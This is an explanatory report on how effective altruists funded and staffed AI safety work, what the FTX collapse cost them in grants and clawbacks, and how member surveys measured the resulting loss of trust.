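# The FTX collapse, the OpenAI board crisis and effective altruists' influence on AI

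## Who were the effective altruists working on AI, and what influence did they have by late 2022?

Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to do the most good they can with their money and time, using evidence and reasoning to decide how. Over the 2010s, some of them concluded that the most useful thing they could do was reduce the dangers of artificial intelligence. In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was the movement's best-known donor. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, and lost the fight that followed. Two of the directors had ties to effective altruism. Before these setbacks, the effective altruists working on AI had been promised a great deal of money and had a small number of people in influential positions.

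### From mosquito nets to AI

Seventeen people involved in the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs the movement's conferences and online forum, chose the name "effective altruism" on 3 December 2011. One of them, the philosopher William MacAskill, defined the idea in *The Definition of Effective Altruism* (2019) as a research project to work out how to do the most good with a given unit of resources, and a practical project to act on the answers. "Good" provisionally means well-being, with everyone's well-being counting equally. The definition does not require people to make sacrifices, a requirement that 80% of the movement's leaders opposed including when surveyed in 2015. It also does not specify a cause, so whether money should go to clinics or to computer scientists depends on which is calculated to do more good.

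Effective altruists' calculations at first led them to favour cheap health measures in poor countries. The standard example is the Against Malaria Foundation, which buys and distributes mosquito nets. A net costs very little relative to its chance of saving a life.

Longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority, changed how effective altruists compared causes. Longtermists argue that future people matter as much as people alive now, that there may be vastly more of them, and that a few events, above all extinction, would determine whether they ever live. If the future could hold a trillion people, lowering the chance of extinction by one in a million would be worth, on average, a million lives, more than most health charities could hope to save. MacAskill defended the view in his book *What We Owe the Future* (2022). MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective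 altruism* (2022), a critical portrait published less than four weeks before FTX failed, described longtermism as having moved from the movement's fringe to its front.

AI safety is research and policy work meant to prevent serious harm from advanced AI, including loss of human control. Benjamin Hilton set out the altruists' case for putting it first in an August 2022 profile for 80,000 Hours, the movement's careers-advice organisation, which rates problems by their scale, their neglectedness and how solvable they look. He guessed that there was about a 10% risk of AI causing an existential catastrophe within a century, meaning human extinction or an equally permanent disempowerment of humanity. He estimated that the world spent around $50 million in 2020 on reducing the worst risks from AI, and billions on making AI more capable. He considered the problem only "moderately tractable".

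The argument depends mostly on the 10% guess, and Hilton was open about how uncertain it was, noting that some experts put the risk at 0.5% and others well above 50%. A one-in-ten chance of catastrophe within a century would alarm even people who care nothing for the far future, so anyone who accepts the number hardly needs longtermism to reach the conclusion. Longtermism does explain why effective altruists were looking at AI years before most other people. In an interview with MIT Technology Review, the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru rejected the whole line of reasoning and found it "very strange" that a search for the most good should end at artificial general intelligence while people were starving.

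This report covers people and organisations linked to effective altruism that work to reduce risks from AI. Their influence is the difference they make to how companies build AI and how governments regulate it. It comes through money, people, positions and credibility, and they can lose one of these without losing the others. For example, a donor can go bankrupt while the researchers he funded keep working, and a director can lose her board seat while grants continue.

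### Money, and the rise of Bankman-Fried

80,000 Hours' *Is effective altruism growing?* (2021) estimated that about $46 billion was committed to the movement's causes in July 2021, though the total could easily be off by $10 billion. Two fortunes made up about 85% of it. Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna accounted for $22.5 billion through their foundation, Good Ventures, and its grantmaking partner Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), and the founders of FTX accounted for $16.5 billion.

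These were promises, and actual giving was about $420 million a year. Around 60% of that came through Open Philanthropy, and the FTX founders had so far given only millions a year. Most of the money did not go to AI. According to Inside Philanthropy's *FTX Collapsed and Sam Bankman-Fried’s Wealth Vaporized. Where Does Effective Altruism Stand?* (2022), Open Philanthropy had distributed $500 million in 2022 by August, and global health was its largest area. MIT Technology Review put Open Philanthropy's total spending on AI risk since its founding at $260 million. That is modest for a large foundation, but it was a lot for a field in which the whole world spent perhaps $50 million a year. A few other rich donors helped, including Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, and Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum.

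Bankman-Fried came to the movement through "earning to give", the idea that some people do the most good by taking a highly paid job and donating the proceeds. The New Statesman (2023) illustrated it with a man choosing between medicine and banking. As a banker, he could pay the salaries of ten doctors who would otherwise go unfunded, and someone else would probably take his place at the hospital.

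After studying physics at MIT, Bankman-Fried joined the trading firm Jane Street, where Matt Wage, another of the seventeen who named the movement, already worked. According to the Chronicle of Philanthropy, which drew on Michael Lewis's book about Bankman-Fried, he left in 2017 because he thought he could save more lives by making more money. His pay at Jane Street might have reached $75 million a year, but he estimated that cryptocurrency trading could bring in $1 million a day. He started a trading firm, Alameda Research, and in 2019 founded FTX.

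In an interview with 80,000 Hours, recorded in February 2022, Sam Bankman-Fried explained why he was willing to take large risks. A second million dollars improves a person's own life less than the first did, so it makes sense to be cautious with one's own wealth. He argued that this does not apply to charity until the sums reach many billions, so a donor should care about the average outcome and accept a high chance of failure. When he started FTX, he gave it a 20% chance of any success but thought it worthwhile because the potential gain was so large. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, agreed that staking $10 billion on a coin flip for $20 billion or nothing would be madness for an individual but was "not so crazy" from an altruistic point of view.

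Wiblin introduced Bankman-Fried as the biggest single source of funding committed to effective altruist and longtermist projects. Bankman-Fried said he had given away between $50 million and $100 million and hoped to reach billions a year. He put the chance of giving less than $1 billion in total at under 10%. His foundation had just begun to build a staff, and in February 2022 it launched the Future Fund, its arm for longtermist causes. He had hired Nick Beckstead, another of the seventeen and a former grant investigator at Open Philanthropy, to run the foundation. The two largest funders of AI safety had separate fortunes but relied on the same small circle of people to decide where the money went.

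Effective altruists' wealth was also shrinking for reasons unrelated to FTX. 80,000 Hours had used an estimate of $25 billion for Moskovitz's fortune, much of it in Facebook shares. By November 2022, Fortune (2022) put it at $6.8 billion, at the low end of published estimates. In 2021, 80,000 Hours had warned that the movement's holdings were heavily tilted towards Facebook and FTX, and that the value of FTX could easily fall by 80%.

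### People

80,000 Hours estimated that effective altruism had about 7,400 active members in 2021. Hilton estimated that around 300 people worldwide were working directly on existential risk from AI, with a plausible range of 100 to 1,500. About two-thirds of them did technical research. Some worked at the AI companies, and others at small institutes: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, one of the oldest groups in the field; the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford; the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, which Tallinn co-founded; and the newer Alignment Research Center.

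Not all 300 would have called themselves effective altruists, but many would have. A reader asked Hilton why the field was still so small after a decade near the top of the movement's agenda. He replied that hardly anyone outside effective altruism worked on the problem, so a new AI safety organisation had probably been started by effective altruists, and would look like one of theirs even if it hadn't been. This made effective altruists nearly indispensable to the field, and it meant that any damage to the movement's reputation would also hurt the field.

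Effective altruists were also young, and much of their influence was still to come. The average member was 29, and 80,000 Hours reported that about two members were building skills and credentials for every one trying to have an impact right away.

Luke Kemp, a researcher at the Cambridge centre, told MIT Technology Review that a few key funders, knowingly or not, selected for ideas that matched their own ideology, and that researchers had to speak the funders' language to get ahead. He and his colleague Carla Zoe Cremer had circulated a paper making a similar argument in 2021. Kemp was describing influence over the study of AI risk, which was easier to gain than influence over the companies that build AI.

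### Positions, and the OpenAI grant

The altruists made their boldest attempt to gain influence in March 2017, when Open Philanthropy (2017) announced a grant to OpenAI of $30 million over three years, paid in equal annual instalments. OpenAI was then a charity less than two years old. It had approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded with a different proposal, under which its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy said this partnership was a more important reason for the grant than anything the money would pay for.

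Open Philanthropy reasoned that if AI transformed the world within about twenty years, a handful of leading laboratories would influence the outcome far more than groups that only studied the risks. It thought only two organisations, OpenAI and DeepMind, clearly qualified, and that a place inside one of them would help to make safety research respectable and give safety researchers somewhere to work. It accepted that the chance of a large effect might be small. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* (2017) recorded a grant to MIRI in October 2017 of $3.75 million over three years, an eighth of the size of the OpenAI grant.

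The size of the grant drew criticism at once. Benjamin Hoffman (2017) calculated in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* that it exceeded all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He doubted that the money meant much to OpenAI, and thought the company was getting an endorsement from the best-funded organisation worried about AI risk, even though it was building the technology. If he was right, the altruists gained their position by lending OpenAI their credibility.

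Open Philanthropy also disclosed personal ties to OpenAI. Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He left in 2021, according to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026), and also founded the Alignment Research Center. The Amodeis left OpenAI and co-founded a rival, Anthropic. Fortune (2025) reported that Karnofsky eventually joined Anthropic to work on its safety policy.

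It is hard to establish whether the board seat changed anything at OpenAI, because boards deliberate in private. Open Philanthropy had disagreed with OpenAI's early emphasis on distributing AI as widely as possible, but it said that OpenAI's published views had moved closer to Open Philanthropy's before the grant, so the grant cannot explain that shift.

Karnofsky left the board in autumn 2021. *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, on John Loeber's personal blog, attributes his departure to a conflict of interest created by his wife's new company. Shortly before he left, OpenAI (2021) had announced that Helen Toner, director of strategy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), was joining the board. Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, which also funded CSET. Loeber infers that Karnofsky picked her to take over his seat. The evidence is circumstantial,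 but a director with a background in the movement did follow him, and she was still on the board in November 2023.

Effective altruists had also gained some influence in government. 80,000 Hours wrote in 2021 that several people interested in the movement had taken senior posts in Britain and the United States since 2015, without naming them. The movement had less success in elections. In 2022 a political action committee that Bankman-Fried had set up spent $11 million supporting Carrick Flynn, a former member of the Future of Humanity Institute, in a Democratic primary for Congress in Oregon. Voters wondered who was paying for the advertisements, and Flynn lost.

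### Credibility

Public attention to effective altruism peaked in the months before FTX failed. In *The reluctant prophet of effective altruism*, a *New Yorker* profile of MacAskill, Lewis-Kraus (2022) asked whether followers who had set out to help the global poor had seen the threat from runaway AI clearly or lost their way. Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism*, an interview by the economist Tyler Cowen, presented Bankman-Fried as a leading practitioner of effective altruism. Even MIT Technology Review's hostile article quoted David Callahan, editor of Inside Philanthropy, calling the movement an "overdue, much-needed counterweight" to the inefficiency of elite giving.

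There is less evidence that effective altruists were respected among AI researchers than that they received good press. MacAskill credited the movement with significant help in making technical AI safety a mainstream area of machine learning, and 80,000 Hours listed the field's acceptance among its successes, though it called this a matter of judgement. Both belonged to the movement they were assessing. Gebru's reaction shows that some prominent people in AI research regarded the altruists' concerns as science fiction.

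The press also focused on a couple of people. 80,000 Hours had called the success of FTX "arguably a huge vindication" of earning to give. By autumn 2022, a newcomer to effective altruism was quite likely to have heard of it through Bankman-Fried, whose success the movement had come to see as proof that its ideas worked.

### The order of events

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 December 2011 | Seventeen people at CEA choose the name "effective altruism" |
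| March 2017 | Open Philanthropy announces its $30 million grant to OpenAI; Karnofsky is to join the board |
| 2019 | Bankman-Fried founds FTX |
| 8 September 2021 | OpenAI announces that Toner has joined its board; Karnofsky leaves that autumn |
| February 2022 | The Future Fund opens |
| 11 November 2022 | FTX files for bankruptcy |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 17 November 2023 | OpenAI's board fires Altman |

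The Future Fund's entire staff resigned at the time of the bankruptcy, according to a new introduction that 80,000 Hours (2022) added to its interview with Bankman-Fried. ChatGPT came out nineteen days after the bankruptcy filing and brought AI more public attention than it had ever had. Comparing the altruists' standing in autumn 2022 with their standing a year later therefore captures the effects of both the FTX scandal and the AI boom. Altman was fired at the end of that period, when far more people were watching OpenAI's board than had noticed Toner joining it.

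## How much money did AI safety lose when FTX collapsed?

The Future Fund was less than nine months old when FTX failed. AI safety researchers lost grants the fund had promised them and, in some cases, money it had already paid. Nobody seems to have published a total, but the available figures suggest tens of millions of dollars. That was a lot for such a small field, though far less than Bankman-Fried had hoped to give.

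### What the Future Fund promised

The Future Fund planned to give away at least $100 million in 2022 and "in principle" up to $1 billion, according to its launch statement from the end of February, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Announcing the Future Fund* (2022). The safe development of AI came first on its list of interests, followed by biological catastrophes. Blockworks' *FTX Launches Philanthropic Fund With Plans To Deploy at Least $100M* reported that the fund belonged to the FTX Foundation, whose money came mainly from Bankman-Fried. Nick Beckstead ran the fund with Leopold Aschenbrenner, Avital Balwit, Ketan Ramakrishnan and William MacAskill.

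The five people at the FTX Future Fund could not look closely at $1 billion worth of projects, so they spent much of 2022 testing ways to give money away faster. The fund's only detailed account of its grants, published that June, listed 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million (FTX Future Fund, 2022). The staff had picked 25 of these themselves, worth about $73 million. An open call drew more than 1,700 applications in three weeks, and the fund accepted 4% of them, for a total of about $26 million.

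The fund gave out the remaining $31 million through "regranting", in which more than 100 people received their own budgets, ranging from $100,000 to a few million dollars, and chose whom to support. Staff checked each choice for possible harms and conflicts of interest, and usually approved it within 72 hours. The fund set aside more than $100 million for a trial of the scheme lasting until the autumn.

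AI accounted for 76 of the 262 grants but only $20 million of the money, about 15%. Biological risks got $30 million and the effective altruism movement got $34 million. The typical AI grant was small, and the biggest the fund named was $5 million for Ought, which was building a research assistant on top of a language model. Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell, got $1.5 million for work on alignment. Up to $490,000 went to a summer programme teaching AI safety to as many as 100 students, and more than 20 students got between $3,000 and $20,000 each for summer research, mostly on AI safety.

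AI safety depended on FTX for more than the $20 million, because it also relied on organisations that the fund counted under other headings. CEA, which ran the conferences and student groups where many AI safety researchers first met the field, got about $14 million. Lightcone Infrastructure got $2 million to provide office space and run LessWrong, a forum where much of the discussion of AI risk takes place. Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors and makes its own grants, got $15 million for longtermist causes. It is impossible to say how much of this money served AI safety, but the true share was clearly higher than 15%.

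Sixty of the 76 AI grants came through regranting, which made them hard to replace. The fund's staff expected that other donors would have funded the best of the projects they picked themselves, but they thought most of the regrants had gone to projects they would not otherwise have known about. A large organisation such as CEA could ask another foundation for funding, but a graduate student backed only by one well-connected regrantor had to start the search for funding again.

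### Why the totals differ

The EA Forum's *Future Fund*, an encyclopedia-style entry on the movement's own website, puts the fund's lifetime grants at around $100 million, less than the fund had reported by June. The two figures may measure different things. The June total covers what the team had approved, including investments in companies, such as $10 million for the vaccine developer HelixNano. The team later admitted that it would probably be unable to pay many of its commitments, so $100 million is a plausible estimate of the money that actually left FTX. But the entry gives no breakdown, and the figure may simply be imprecise.

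The amount promised by November was almost certainly higher than $132 million. In June the staff expected to approve another $25 million or so soon, and the regrantors had used less than a third of their money. About 35% of regranted money had gone to AI. At that rate, the remaining $69 million would have given AI projects roughly another $24 million, more than doubling the June figure for AI. That estimate is probably too high, since over half of the regrantors had not yet made any grants. A reasonable guess is that the fund had promised between $20 million and $45 million to projects it classed as AI by the time it closed.

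### From unpaid grants to clawback

The fund's five staff resigned in the week of the bankruptcy. In *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned*, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote that they could no longer process grants and had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity" of the business that funded them. Daily Nous, a news site for philosophers, listed work on AI among the academic projects at risk in *Cryptocurrency Chaos Affects Academic Grants* (2022). The loss was immediate for people still waiting for their money. Some had made plans around it, because the fund had been paying people to change careers, with more than 30 grants of between $1,450 and $175,000.

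People who had already received the money faced a different problem. When a company goes bankrupt, its estate, meaning its remaining property under new managers, can sue to recover some of the payments the company made before it failed. This is called clawback, and its purpose is to share what is left among everyone the company owes, rather than favor creditors who were paid sooner.

Under American law, a bankruptcy estate can generally recover payments that an insolvent company made to its existing creditors in the 90 days before it filed for bankruptcy. FTX filed on 11 November 2022, so that period began on 13 August. But a charitable gift is usually not the repayment of a debt, and a separate rule covers transfers for which an insolvent company got nothing of similar value in return. That rule covers transfers made up to two years before the filing under federal law, and often four under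 state law, even if the recipient did nothing wrong. The Future Fund opened in February 2022, so all of its grants fell within the two-year period.

The estate's later actions support this. It recovered everything that Effective Ventures, the legal parent of CEA and 80,000 Hours, had received from FTX in 2022, and the fund had approved its $14 million for CEA before the 90-day window opened. The estate also sought documents from the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit in San Francisco. According to PYMNTS's *FTX Seeks Answers on Sam Bankman-Fried’s Payment to AI Nonprofit*, the Center received FTX money between May and September 2022, and the estate went to court in October 2023 for documents about the payments after the Center refused to provide them.

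Some of the damage therefore came from grantees who had money in the bank but were afraid to spend it. Employers worried about paying salaries with money they might have to return, or that customers had lost to fraud. Open Philanthropy staff encouraged people in this position to apply for new funding, which suggests that they regarded frozen money as a real loss. One reader asked whether Open Philanthropy could instead guarantee to cover clawbacks, which might cost little if clawbacks were rare. Open Philanthropy did not expect to offer this. Another reader pointed out that lawyers are more willing to sue a student if they know a rich foundation will pay.

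### What grantees gave back

The largest repayment by an effective altruist organisation came from Effective Ventures, which had separate charities in Britain and the United States. Its leadership confirmed in *EV updates*, posted after Bankman-Fried's conviction in late 2023, that the two charities had paid the estate $26,786,503, equal to everything they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. *Habryka's Quick takes* summarised a court motion to settle with the American charity for $22.5 million, and Britain's charity regulator recorded $4,246,503 from the British one, which is consistent with that total.

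In return, the estate gave up a smaller claim to about $2.7 million that FTX's side had sent the American charity in 2018 and 2019. A reader of Habryka's post thought the charity would have had a good defence for the 2018 payments, which were more than four years old when FTX filed for bankruptcy, but almost none for the 2022 payments.

This does not mean AI safety lost $26.8 million. Most of the American charity's share had been earmarked for CEA and Longview, with $2.5 million for the Atlas Fellowship, a scholarship scheme for talented teenagers, and around $750,000 for the Long-Term Future Fund, which does support AI safety researchers. Effective Ventures also told donors that its projects would not have to find any more money. It had paid partly with FTX money it still held and partly with money that an unnamed donor had agreed to put towards the settlement. Habryka guessed the donor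 was Open Philanthropy. If he was right, the cost fell on Open Philanthropy's other potential grantees rather than on CEA.

Christiano's Alignment Research Center said it would return its $1.25 million FTX grant. Its statement, as copied on the Longterm Wiki, describes the money as belonging "morally (if not legally)" to FTX's customers or creditors. Open Philanthropy also granted the Center $1.25 million, to be paid over two years, which it described as general support following an earlier grant in March 2022. The matching sum may mean that this grant replaced the FTX money, or it may be a coincidence.

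Other recipients had no connection to AI safety. Pollard and Randles (2023) reported in *Stanford University will return ‘entirety’ of gifts alleged to total $5.5 million* that Stanford promised to return gifts that the estate put at $5.5 million. Most of that money had been for pandemic work.

The best overall figure comes from an independent examiner appointed by the bankruptcy court, whom Molly, a member of Open Philanthropy's legal team, quoted in *FTX Examiner Report*. FTX had made more than 1,200 charitable donations, and by spring 2024 the estate had recovered about $70 million from over 50 nonprofits without going to trial. It started with the largest donations and worked down, and its lawyers decided that the smallest were not worth the expense of pursuing. This was good news for many AI safety researchers, whose grants were mostly small, but it did not guarantee that they could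 keep the money. Molly knew of many people with grants under $50,000 who had received letters demanding repayment.

The $70 million includes repayments from universities, hospitals and other charities FTX had supported, so only part of it came from effective altruists. Effective Ventures repaid more than a third of it. The total repaid by AI safety groups is unknown.

### What other funders replaced

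Open Philanthropy was the only funder large enough to take over many of the abandoned grants, but within days of the collapse its co-chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, announced a pause on most new commitments to AI safety, biosecurity and building the effective altruism movement. Open Philanthropy would keep its existing promises and still make urgent grants that were clearly good enough. Karnofsky expected to spend billions on these causes over the coming decades, but he now had to choose among many more applicants with less money.

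In *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees impacted by recent events*, Open Philanthropy then invited applications from Future Fund grantees who had never received their money, or who wanted to set it aside or return it. It would judge them by the same standard as other applicants, with some allowance for the benefits of stability, and it warned that a sizeable fraction might be rejected. Other donors could contribute six figures or more, or ask Open Philanthropy to forward them particular kinds of application. Nonlinear, a small effective altruist nonprofit, announced its own emergency funding on 13 November.

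Readers disagreed about how generous Open Philanthropy should be. One pointed out that the researchers, the ideas and the Future Fund's vetting were still there, so an extra dollar ought to do more good than it had before the crash. He suggested asking the fund's former staff which grants they were most enthusiastic about and paying for those. Another replied that a project did not deserve to survive just because FTX had chosen it, and preferred giving people three months of pay to help them move on. Open Philanthropy's policy was closer to the second view.

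The pause lasted until around the end of December. To set a new standard, Karnofsky's team ranked nearly all the longtermist grants Open Philanthropy had made over the previous 18 months, along with some made by FTX-linked funders. They sorted the grants into tiers and worked out how far down the list they could afford to go. In Open Philanthropy's *We’re no longer “pausing most new longtermist funding commitments”*, Karnofsky reported that 40% of its own past spending would certainly have qualified under the new standard and another 30% would have qualified under some conditions. His best guess was that 55% would have qualified in total, which meant that Open Philanthropy would now turn down almost half of what it had recently funded.

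FTX's collapse was only one reason Open Philanthropy raised its standard for grants. Open Philanthropy's assets lost almost half their value during 2022, mostly because share prices fell, according to Berger's *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023*. It had responded in the middle of the year, before FTX was known to be in trouble, by cutting its planned funding for charities recommended by GiveWell, which evaluates global health programmes, from $500 million to $350 million. The number of people applying for longtermist grants was also growing. Even if FTX had survived, Open Philanthropy would probably have raised its standard, though by less.

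Karnofsky expected longtermist spending to stay flat or rise despite the higher standard, because so many good projects now lacked a funder. Open Philanthropy recommended over $650 million in grants across all its causes in 2022 and expected to recommend over $700 million in 2023. Roughly 30% of its giving up to then had gone to longtermist causes. If that share held in 2022, about $200 million of that year's grants went to these causes. The Future Fund had approved $132 million in its first four months.

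It is not known how many of the Future Fund's grants Open Philanthropy took over. Open Philanthropy reports $753,162 for former grantees who needed help changing careers, but it lists its support for organisations elsewhere, mixed in with its other grants. The $753,162 would not have covered even the fund's seven largest awards to individuals if each was close to the $175,000 maximum. Organisations such as CEA and the Alignment Research Center already had a relationship with Open Philanthropy and were in a much better position than individual researchers.

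### The shares in Anthropic

FTX's largest payment to anyone working on AI safety was an investment in Anthropic, separate from the Future Fund. Bankman-Fried bought about 8% of the company for $500 million in 2021 through the FTX subsidiary Clifton Bay, according to Unchained, a cryptocurrency news site. The investment was 25 times the amount the Future Fund had approved for AI by June 2022. FTX owned the shares, so its bankruptcy estate took control of them when the exchange failed.

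FTX's Anthropic shares became much more valuable over the following year, as interest in AI grew. In autumn 2023 Amazon and Google agreed to invest up to a combined $6 billion in Anthropic. The American Bankruptcy Institute reported that the bankruptcy court in Delaware allowed the FTX estate to sell its shares after compromising with a group of customers who had objected. In March 2024 the estate agreed to sell two-thirds of its stake for $884 million. The largest buyer was a company tied to Mubadala, Abu Dhabi's state investment fund, which took nearly $500 million of the shares, according to Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares*. Jane Street, Bankman-Fried's former employer, bought nearly $100 million, and funds managed by Fidelity bought over $44 million. At the same price, the whole stake was worth about $1.3 billion.

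The proceeds went to the estate, which was collecting money to repay FTX's customers and other creditors. Anthropic kept the $500 million that FTX had invested, because the estate was selling existing shares to new owners. Effective altruists lost the chance that Bankman-Fried would one day sell the shares and donate the profit. That would have required him to keep his promises as well as stay solvent.

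Neither the $500 million nor the $884 million should be counted among AI safety's losses. Anthropic used the investment to build a company, and AI safety was only part of its work. The gain also probably never belonged to the altruists, since FTX owed its customers far more than it could pay.

### Political spending

Bankman-Fried's political action committee also spent $11 million on Carrick Flynn's campaign in Oregon, as much as the Future Fund's regrantors had approved for AI in total by mid-June. The committee had spent the money and Flynn had lost before FTX failed, so the bankruptcy didn't affect his campaign. But it left effective altruists without a donor who would spend that much on a single candidate.

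His political donations went well beyond Flynn, and many had more to do with cryptocurrency than with altruist causes, though there is no reliable way to separate the two. The Future Fund also supported policy research, which cost much less. It gave the Federation of American Scientists $1 million to employ a researcher and an assistant for three years to work on AI policy and the immigration of skilled workers.

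The table sets out what is known about each sum.

| Money | Promised | Paid | Returned or recovered | Replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future Fund, all causes | About $132 million by mid-June 2022; November total unknown | Perhaps around $100 million | Unknown | Unknown |
| Future Fund grants classed as AI | $20 million by mid-June 2022; perhaps up to $45 million by November | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
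| FTX money to Effective Ventures, 2022 | Unknown | $26.8 million | $26.8 million | In part, by an unnamed donor; amount unknown |
| FTX grant to the Alignment Research Center | $1.25 million | $1.25 million | Center intended to return all of it | Open Philanthropy gave $1.25 million, not described as a replacement |
| Grants to individuals changing careers | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | $753,162 from Open Philanthropy |
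| All FTX donations to nonprofits | Unknown | Unknown | About $70 million by spring 2024 | Unknown |
| FTX stake in Anthropic | Not a grant | $500 million | $884 million for two-thirds of the shares, to the FTX estate | Not applicable |
| Political spending on Flynn | Unknown | $11 million | Unknown | Unknown |

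## How far did the FTX collapse reduce trust in effective altruism?

After FTX failed, many effective altruists lost trust in the movement's leaders and organisations, though far fewer lost trust in its ideas. Most Americans had never heard of effective altruism, and the scandal did little to change that. Pollsters did not survey officials, staff at AI companies or major donors, the people whose opinions mattered most to the movement's influence.

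### What members thought in December 2022

The research organisation Rethink Priorities was already running its regular survey of the movement's members when FTX went bankrupt. Working with CEA, it added questions about the crisis and offered a separate form to people who had already finished. Of the 3,567 people who completed the main survey, 1,012 answered the new questions. Another 300 filled in the separate form, for a total of 1,312. Both surveys closed on 1 January 2023.

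Respondents rated their current satisfaction with the effective altruism community out of 10, and also rated from memory how satisfied they had been at the start of November 2022. The average fell by 0.54 points and the median from 8 to 7. People may misremember how they felt before a scandal, but some members had answered before the news broke, so Rethink Priorities could also plot satisfaction by response date. It fell after the crisis began. Satisfaction declined at every level of engagement, which suggests that the fall did not arise only because keen members tend to respond early.

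Members worried much more about the movement's people and institutions than about its philosophy. Fifty-eight per cent said the crisis had given them concerns about its central organisations, such as CEA, Open Philanthropy and 80,000 Hours. Fifty-five per cent had concerns about the community and its norms, 48% about the leaders of those organisations, and only 25% about the principles of effective altruism. Thirty-one per cent had lost substantial trust in the movement's public figures or leaders, other than those who worked at FTX or Alameda. Large majorities still tended to trust each of the three organisations, Open Philanthropy most and CEA least.

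Thirty-eight per cent of respondents said they were less likely to associate themselves with effective altruism in public, though about half of these agreed only mildly. I think this is the survey's most important result for AI, because effective altruists' influence depended partly on people in government and companies being willing to vouch for one another and for the movement's ideas, and they could stop doing so while still believing the ideas.

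Members who gave priority to longtermist causes, including AI risk, reported fewer concerns than other members, trusted Open Philanthropy and 80,000 Hours more, and were less likely to distance themselves from the movement. The reverse tended to be true of members who cared most about global poverty and mental health. This is a little surprising, since longtermist projects had depended most on Bankman-Fried's money. Satisfaction, however, fell by similar amounts in every group. The most involved members had more concerns than others about the organisations and their leaders, but fewer about the philosophy.

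Forty-seven per cent of members thought the community had responded well to the collapse so far, and 21% disagreed. They were almost evenly split on whether the community should look very different as a result, with 39% for and 42% against.

### Was that a small effect or a large one?

Rethink Priorities described the fall in satisfaction as significant but small, and CEA staff largely agreed. Other members thought they were playing down a serious blow. One argued that anyone who rates a community 3 out of 10 has probably left it and doesn't fill in its surveys, so in practice answers run from about 7 to 9.5. A drop of 0.54 is about a fifth of that range. A CEA manager replied that people who care little about the movement may also not follow its scandals, which would bias the survey in the opposite direction.

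Among the 951 people who gave both ratings, 43% were less satisfied after the collapse, 53% were equally satisfied and 4% were more satisfied. Of those whose ratings fell, two-thirds went down by one point, 22% by two and 11% by three to five.

The size of the drop in standard deviations, a measure of how widely answers spread, depends on the method used. One method looks at the direction in which each person moved. Adding the 42.7% who were more satisfied before the collapse to half of the 53.2% who didn't change gives 69.3%, where 50% would mean no overall shift. That corresponds to about 0.7 standard deviations, which textbooks would usually call medium to large. Another method divides the average drop, 0.54, by the standard deviation of satisfaction among members, which was 1.73 in the 2024 member survey. That gives about 0.3 standard deviations, which textbooks would call small.

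Both calculations are sound. The drop in satisfaction was small compared with the ordinary differences in how members rated their community, but more than ten people became less satisfied for every one who became more satisfied.

Loss of trust in the leadership probably matters more than the fall in satisfaction, since someone whose satisfaction went from 8 to 7 may have carried on as before. Nearly a third of respondents said they had lost substantial trust in the leadership. But there is no earlier figure to compare this with, so respondents had to judge for themselves whether their trust had fallen, in a questionnaire that was explicitly about a scandal.

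### Who was missing from the survey

Rethink Priorities acknowledged that selection bias, which arises when the people who answer a survey differ from those it is supposed to represent, could run in either direction. Angry members might have been more eager to respond, or they might have left already. Those who quit in November 2022 would probably not have answered the movement's survey in December.

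There is little sign that members avoided the subject. Of those invited to answer the FTX questions at the end of the main survey, 80.1% agreed, compared with 83.1% who agreed to answer optional questions before the FTX ones were added. The response was lower among people who had already finished the survey by then, only 300 of whom filled in the separate form meant for them. If the 1,012 people who agreed were 80.1% of those invited, about 1,260 were invited and roughly 2,300 had already finished.

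The respondents also leaned towards groups with more favourable views on some questions. Men were more likely than other members to answer the FTX section (81.9% against 76.3%), although they had been less likely to answer the earlier optional questions. Men were also less concerned about the community's norms and principles. This imbalance probably made the results slightly too favourable, but it is too small to have changed them much.

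The survey's date matters at least as much, because the survey closed before further bad news, including allegations that the movement's leaders had received warnings about Bankman-Fried's behaviour, a case of sexual misconduct by a senior figure, and a row over an old offensive email by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. One reader expected that the results would have looked significantly worse in March 2023.

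### A year later

The same researchers surveyed members again between 11 December 2023 and 3 January 2024, and only 398 people took part this time. Their average satisfaction was 6.77, down from 6.99 in December 2022. Among people the researchers could match across both surveys, satisfaction fell by 0.41, but this group was so small that the true drop could have been anywhere from almost nothing to 0.86.

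Members also remembered the aftermath of FTX as worse than they had reported at the time. The matched respondents had rated their satisfaction at an average of 7.4 in December 2022, but a year later they recalled it as 6.9. They may have misremembered, though the researchers thought it more likely that they were recalling early 2023, after more of the scandal had come out. In that case, satisfaction reached its lowest point in 2023 and had partly recovered by the end of the year. Either way, this half-point discrepancy is a reason to be careful with the original 0.54, which also depended on memory, though over weeks rather than a year.

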